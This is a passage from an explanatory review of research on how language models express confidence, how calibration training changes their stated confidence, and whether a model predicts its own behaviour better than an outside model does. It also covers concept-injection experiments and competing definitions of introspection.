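The repair shows that the hidden states contain useful information and that the ratings can reflect it with help. It is weaker evidence that the model's own rating is a faulty readout of this information, because the probe was trained on answers already marked right or wrong and the researchers chose how far to push each rating. The probe also worked before the model had answered, so it may mostly have detected hard questions.

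How the model is asked also matters. Miao and Ungar measured the cosine of the angle between the directions for high confidence and high accuracy. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and −1 means they are opposite. The cosine reached +0.26 when the model only rated its chances, and fell as low as −0.63 when it had to give a rating and a solution in the same reply.

Sometimes a model's stated confidence is still useful for ranking its answers, and only the numbers are wrong. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.758 for stated confidence, against 0.756 for a probe. Yet when it stated a probability of 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. This is closer to Ben's problem than to Ada's. The ranking was less reliable on questions from one outside news source, where the AUROC of stated confidence dropped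 to 0.587.

### What training repairs

Training can lower a model's stated confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), Llama-3-8B's average stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 52 percentage points before calibration training and by 4.5 afterwards. Training moved many wrong answers from high ratings to low ones instead of lowering every rating equally, mainly by changing how late layers turn hidden states into a rating.

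Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to write a confidence rating based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. The preregistered plan was to train only on questions whose most common answer was correct. This left almost no examples of low confidence, and the AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. Cacioli then trained on all the questions, which raised the AUROC to 0.77, while training on shuffled ratings gave 0.50. But the model now wrote either 5% or 95% almost every time, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 57% to 50%. On a test of other subjects, the AUROC reached only 0.62.

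In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. Before training, the models' written estimates had a correlation of 0.04 with this probability. After training, their predictions had a correlation of 0.73 on topics outside the training set, although some of the improvement may come from reading the predictions with a probe instead of asking for a number.

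The team compared these predictions with a second quantity, the consistency of the model's answers:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong, but its consistency is 0.88 either way.

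The predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed accuracy on arithmetic and consistency on medicine:

| Correlation of trained confidence with | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic questions | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medical questions | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic test closely resembled the training questions, while the medical test covered new specialties. On the medical test, the model often predicted success on questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when the team tested them on science and medicine. On individual questions, predictions were closer to consistency the more the question differed from the nearest training questions.

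Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learnt their track record on familiar topics and relied on the consistency of their answers for other topics. Consistency is usually a good sign, but a model can also make the same mistake every time. Consistency alone doesn't explain the results of the commitment study, however, because stated confidence predicted abstention beyond what could be predicted from the token probability of the chosen option, which is itself close to a measure of consistency.

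A more optimistic result comes from Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They put each trivia question to a model and, in a separate prompt, asked whether it knew the answer. Their score is a version of d′:

type 2 d′ = z(share of "yes" when right) − z(share of "yes" when wrong)

Their results imply these shares:

| | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | Type 2 d′ |
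|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B before training | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B after training | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

Gemini's replies matched its results on 91% of questions, mainly because it was nearly always right and nearly always replied "yes". The trained Qwen model was right on only 51% of questions, but its replies were more informative than Gemini's.

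The training scored many copies of a model, each with small random changes to the weights, and moved the model's weights towards the changes that scored well. A right answer with "yes" earned 2 points, any answer with "no" earned 1, and a wrong answer with "yes" earned nothing. If the scoring had rewarded only the match between reply and result, a model could have earned full marks by getting every question wrong and always replying "no".

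The improvement carried over to a prompt that was not used in training and that invited the model to write "I don't know". With this prompt, Qwen2.5 3B's choice to answer or abstain matched its actual results 78% of the time, up from 60%.

Park and colleagues also wanted to rule out familiarity with a question as a cue. They taught a smaller Qwen model the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, which raised its accuracy from 1% to 52%. Training on ordinary trivia then raised its type 2 d′ on the fictional questions from 0.20 to 0.65. This rules out familiarity from before the experiment, but the lessons made half the questions familiar. The test probably mixed taught and untaught questions, since accuracy was about half, so a model could do well by replying "yes" to wording it had seen before. Showing the model every question but only half the answers would be a better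 control.

Researchers can also give up on truth as the target and train a model's words to match its own uncertainty. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls this match faithful calibration. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train for it by having a model rate each sentence it writes and comparing the ratings with how well repeated samples agree. The model also predicts what share of its ratings will turn out faithful. If the prediction is P and the true share is F, replies with above-average faithfulness have that part of their learning signal multiplied by

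1 + [1 − (P − F)²]

When the true share is 0.8, predicting 0.8 doubles the signal and predicting 0.3 multiplies it by 1.75. The method improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward also includes correctness and ordinary calibration, because faithfulness alone would be a poor safeguard. For example, a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital in every sample and adds "100% sure" is perfectly faithful, even though its answer is wrong.

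### How far the comparison with people goes

People's ratings also differ from their private estimates. People favour round numbers, and those who decide in pairs adjust their ratings to suit their partner. Fleming and Lau describe a modest subject who rates everything low. These habits lose the most information when they push ratings to the end of the scale. Someone who adds 40 points to every estimate to impress others will report private estimates of 60%, 75% and 90% all as 100%. The ratings no longer show which answers the person is surer of, though the person still knows. Small models seem similar when their ratings barely vary but their hidden states contain information that the ratings leave out.

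Experimenters can give people a reason to report their confidence honestly by fining them according to the Brier score. A person who is privately 70% sure but reports 100% has an expected penalty of 0.30. Reporting 70% lowers it to 0.21, the minimum for someone who is 70% sure. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have trained models directly on the same score.

People's confidence may also follow consistency or commitment. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, which found that people's confidence in what they saw reflected the consistency of their answers more than their accuracy. Confidence guides people's later choices, but Kumaran points out that studies of people rarely test whether the same ratings predict a later choice better than they predict whether the answer was correct. Without that comparison, we can't treat the gap in the commitment study as a difference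 between models and people.

The comparison with a boastful person is weaker when it comes to the source of the distortion. A boastful person usually keeps a private estimate and uses it when there is something to lose, so changing the incentives can reveal it. Training, however, changes the weights that produce both a model's internal signals and its words. Chatbots commonly learn from people who compare answers and choose the better one. If those raters cannot check the facts and prefer a confident tone, training rewards sounding confident whether the answer is right or wrong, and the model may not keep a private estimate at all.

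Miao and Ungar's figures only partly fit this explanation. Llama's average stated confidence rose from 45–52% to 88% after chatbot training, and Qwen's rose from 60–67% to 88%, but Mistral's barely changed. Some of the rise may be justified, because chatbot training can also improve accuracy. All three models were already badly calibrated before that training, so raters cannot be the only cause of the miscalibration. Steering directions taken from the earlier versions still changed stated confidence in the chatbots, which suggests that the training kept much of the mechanism behind stated confidence and changed its default level.

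Kumaran suggests that rewards for style, caution and abstention may have tied stated confidence to commitment, but the study did not compare models at different stages of training. The two-phase experiment could test this if it were run on one model before and after training on raters' feedback. If these rewards are responsible, the gap between how well stated confidence predicts abstention and how well it predicts correctness should widen after that training.

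## Whether a model's confidence draws on access to itself

A model can predict its own mistakes well by recognizing which questions are hard for it, without examining its own internal state. The model that gave 90% confidence on every easy question and 40% on every hard one did only this, and anyone who had seen its marked answers could learn to make the same predictions.

To test whether a model has privileged access to itself, researchers compare its forecasts of its own accuracy with another model's. They grade the target model's answers and train both models on the results. Both then predict whether the target will answer new questions correctly. If the target can use internal information about whether it will be right, it should predict better than the other model. Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models suggested only a small advantage of this kind.

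### Forecasting right answers

A later test on larger models found no advantage for models predicting their own results. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to forecast their own and each other's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects. In one version the forecasters received both the question and the target model's answer, and in the other they received only the question.

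When the models could see the answer, Qwen judged both models more accurately than Llama did. Qwen also answered more questions correctly (83.5% against Llama's 78.3%), so it could often use its own knowledge to check an answer. Hiding the answer removed that help, and the two were then about equally good at predicting whether either model would answer correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time.

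Those two figures reveal less than they seem to. Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so a forecaster that predicted success every time would also score about 78%. The AUROC gives no credit for such a constant forecast. Xiao and colleagues report it for a related comparison, in which the judge saw the answer:

| Who judged the answers | Llama 3.1 8B's answers | Gemma 3 27B's answers |
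|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without training | 0.807 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on that model's record | 0.857 | 0.811 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on eight models' records | 0.890 | 0.865 |

The outsider had studied thousands of marked answers and the insider none, so the table can't show that a model would do worse than an outsider after studying its own record. The last row is more informative, because the records of seven other models improved the forecasts about this one. Much of what can be learned from a model's record must therefore be common to all of them.

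### How agreement between models can hide an advantage

If models tend to fail on the same questions, a tie between insider and outsider is hard to interpret. Suppose models A and B get the same result, right or wrong, on 80 of 100 questions, and B's hidden states perfectly predict whether B will be right but contain nothing about A. A probe that uses B's states to predict A's results will be correct 80 times. A probe on A's own states, using a real but noisy signal, might also be correct 80 times. The scores are equal even though A has information about itself that B lacks. But the probe on B is wrong on all 20 questions where the models' results differ.

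Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used this idea with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their probes read each model's hidden state at the end of the question, before the model produced any answer. Pairs of models got the same result on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Across all questions, probes on the target model's own states had no reliable advantage over probes on another model's states.

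The team then tested the same probes only on questions where the two models' results differed. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could then have succeeded by predicting the opposite of the other model's result. The target's own states now did better on factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and question set, but not on mathematical questions.

A repeat of the analysis added a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, both as a target and as an outsider. These are the differences in AUROC between the probe on the target's own states and the best probe on another model's states, averaged over layers:

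| Target | Trivia, all questions | Trivia, results differ | Mathematics, results differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

A plausible reason for the contrast is that models have learnt different facts, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem itself. The results across layers fit this explanation. For factual questions, the advantage was near zero in the early layers and became reliable between about a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, roughly where other researchers have found that models retrieve facts. For mathematics, there was no consistent advantage at any depth.

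The factual advantage is real but very small. The published figures imply that, on trivia questions where results differed, probes on the target's own states had AUROCs of about 0.49 to 0.57. Part of the gap must come from probes on the other model's states scoring below chance. In the example of A and B, a probe on A that had no information would score 0.5 and still beat the probe on B. The result shows that hidden states contain information specific to each model, but it gives little reason to think a model could judge itself much better by using that information. A model's own confidence also may not reflect the information a probe can read.

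Some of the information is probably familiarity. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a bare list of its names and nouns, and the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual sets. A name's familiarity depends on what the model has read, so it is a private cue of the kind the cue-based account allows. On school arithmetic problems, where names and nouns give little indication of the calculation, the same change reduced the probes' performance to chance.

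### Forecasting behaviour in general

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from models predicting what they will write, whether or not it is correct. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about replies they had not yet given. For example, a model might be shown the opening words of an encyclopedia article and asked for the second character of the continuation it would write. Before training, models did no better than always guessing the most common reply. Training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 33% to 49%.

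Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies better than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was more capable and had been trained on just as many examples of Llama's behaviour. In a second experiment, the team changed a model's behaviour through further training that included no questions about itself. The model's predictions shifted to match its new behaviour, which another model could not have predicted from the old examples. But models failed to predict longer outputs such as stories, and training models to predict themselves did not improve their results on related tests of self-awareness.

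However, GPT-4o might predict Llama badly only because the two models differ in so many ways. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, allowed for this by comparing 21 open models, some of them nearly identical. For pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical, they measured which sentence each model was more likely to write. They also asked each model which sentence was better. If a model's replies draw on its own knowledge, they should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model.

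A model's replies matched its own probabilities about as well as they matched those of a sibling that differed only in its random starting weights. They matched the probabilities of less similar models less closely. This weakens Binder and colleagues' interpretation but does not refute their result, because their models needed training in self-prediction and these 21 models had none.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues did include such training in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), which reported a null result. They collected odd behaviour from real conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a function that returned random numbers, but nearly always got it right once the parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to forecast whether such edits would change their own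 behaviour. They also trained each model to forecast the other's behaviour, using the same data the other had received about itself. With 23,944 examples per forecaster, neither model predicted itself better than the other model did.

Another group had found an advantage with the same two models on a narrower task, predicting whether removing a planted hint would change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such effects may be fragile. Alternatively, their more varied task might need more data, if a model must learn its general habits before any private signal can help.

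In most other recent comparisons, a different model predicts or explains a model's behaviour as well as the model itself does, or better. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their own past behaviour and predicted how they would behave on new tests. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, compared with 0.28 for a different model that read the same record. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a model explaining itself, and the explainer's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself.

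*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is the main exception. Eighteen models made decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and then explained them. Each model's explanations helped other models predict its decisions in similar cases, and did so better than explanations from outside models that had made the same decision. This held even when the outside model was stronger. A model may therefore know something about the criteria it generally uses, but that knowledge would not tell it whether a particular answer is a mistake.

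### Detecting an injected concept

Other experiments change a model's internal state directly and test whether the model detects the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded hidden states for a concept such as "bread", subtracted those for a control text, and added the difference to the model's residual stream. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that this might happen and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. They often reported an injection before writing anything about the concept, so in those cases they could not have inferred it from their own words.

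Lindsey also wrote prompts that made it look as if the model had replied with an out-of-place word, such as "bread". The model later called the reply an accident. It was more likely to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into its earlier hidden states. This suggests that the model's judgement of whether it meant a reply depends partly on its state before the reply.

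The model seems to detect mostly that something is wrong. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Neither model reported an injection on the few dozen trials without one. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, 74.8% of its guesses were "apple", regardless of the concept injected. Making the model say the concept word beforehand improved naming much more than detection, which suggests that the two use different processes.

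Even Qwen's ability to notice an injected thought depended on the prompt. At a setting where it detected injections well, it also agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it never agreed to this as often as it reported an injected thought.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the detection of injections to a circuit in Gemma 3 27B. One set of features promotes the answer "no" by default, and features in earlier layers respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress that default. The circuit is absent before chatbot training, when the model reported an injection on about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In the trained model, removing the tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 11% to 64% and false reports from 0% to 7%.

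The circuit shows that a report can depend on an internal disturbance by a route that researchers can trace. But detecting disturbances is very different from confidence, because a model that has learnt a false fact may retrieve it with nothing unusual for the circuit to detect.

### Two conditions for introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, which requires a model's report about itself to depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. The other is second-order computation, which requires the report to come from a state that represents something about another internal state, such as "my answer was a guess".

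Their example of a system without second-order computation is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of a hidden state gets too large. The rule could be very reliable, but it doesn't represent the state as its own.

Singh and colleagues first tested for privileged access in a study by Ji-An and others, who derived labels from a model's hidden states and had the model predict them from examples. Singh and colleagues found that the labels could be predicted just as well from the words of the input. When they used arbitrary labels from the same hidden states instead, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

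They then added a third kind of trial to the injection experiment, in which they left the model's hidden states unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported these trials as injections, and the models still confused prompt changes and injections when "a change to the prompt" was one of the options. A general sense that something is unusual would explain both results.

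In another study they review, Plunkett and others trained GPT-4o to choose things such as flats and refrigerators for imaginary people, using random weights for price, size and other features. The model never saw the weights, but its reports of them had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. The table gives Singh and colleagues' verdicts:

| Study | Privileged access | Second-order computation |
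|---|---|---|
| Ji-An and others: labels from hidden states | Not established | Not established |
| Binder and colleagues: one's own future replies | Yes | Open, because the model could work out its reply and read off the character |
| Plunkett and others: learnt weights | Yes, unless the observer can sample many choices | Open, because the model could recall a stored fact about itself |
| Lindsey: injected concepts | Yes, by design | Open, because sensitivity to anything unusual would do |

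By the same standards, Xiao and colleagues' forecasts show no privileged access, while Ashuach and colleagues' factual results show a little, in the model's hidden states but not in anything it reports.

"Second-order" also has a stricter meaning here than it does for Fleming and Daw, whose evaluator needs only a partly separate signal about whether the answer is right. The signal that Kumaran and colleagues found just after Gemma's answers fits that looser meaning, even if it comes only from evaluating the answer as text.

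### Whether a causal link is enough

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition of introspection that does not require privileged access. An internal state only has to cause an accurate report of that state. One example is a model that writes a sentence and then correctly infers whether its temperature setting is high or low.

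Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, replied that this makes introspection too easy. According to the summary of the experiments in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026), a model told to write a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature whatever the actual setting, and one told to write a factual sentence usually reported a low one. Other models could guess the temperature just as well from the same text. Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

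The case for the lightweight definition is strongest when the aim is to know which answers to trust. A user wants a model's confidence to drop when the model lacks the relevant fact, so confidence must depend on what the model has stored, whether or not an outsider could also tell that the fact is missing. Comparing the model with an outsider can miss this dependence entirely. An exact copy of the model would predict its answers as well as the model does, so the comparison would show no advantage even if the model read its own memory perfectly. A near-copy causes the same problem to a lesser degree.

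The strict definition also matters in practice. If an outsider with the same record predicts a model's mistakes equally well, asking the model about itself adds nothing, and a more knowledgeable judge would do better. The temperature experiment also showed that a report can be causally linked to the state it describes and still reflect only the visible text. Lindsey's criteria fall between the two positions. They require a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes through a route that bypasses the model's own output. Lindsey also asks for an internal representation of the state, but acknowledges that the experiments do not show one directly.

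For confidence, the most useful requirement is probably that a model's reports depend on its internal states through such an internal route. Behaviour alone rarely shows this, as *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also argues, so researchers need to intervene on the states and see whether the reports change. The steering experiments on abstention and stated confidence already intervened in this way, though they left open what the steered state represented.

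### How people would do on the strict test

People and monkeys can pass some versions of the test that a transformer cannot. When Kiani and Shadlen showed monkeys identical patterns of dots, the monkeys still chose well when to turn down the sure reward, which an observer who knew only the dots could not have done. People's confidence also varies with the state of their visual cortex when the pattern stays the same. By contrast, the text a transformer reads fully determines its hidden states, so anyone with a copy of the model can recover them. A model can therefore have privileged access only in the sense that outsiders need more computation to get the same information, which is why Song, Lederman and colleagues include the amount of computation in their definition.

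People would do badly on other versions. The participants who assessed a job applicant explained their judgements little better than outsiders did. Koriat's students had private evidence in the letters that came to mind, but they appear to have inferred from it that they knew the string. That falls short of the dedicated capacity to inspect one's own states that Singh and colleagues have in mind. Singh and colleagues accept that inferential introspection is easier to achieve, and they criticise only claims about the stronger kind.

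Fleming and Daw's model of confidence would also fail the requirement to beat an outsider with equal resources. In the earlier example with moving dots, where the correlation was 0.6, the person doubted about 30% of their wrong answers and 3% of their right ones. Suppose a friend with equally good eyesight watches the same dots and hears the answer. The friend's noise is independent of the person's, so whatever misled the person is less likely to mislead the friend. With the correlation set to zero in the same formula, the friend would doubt about 57% of the wrong answers and still only 3% of the right ones.
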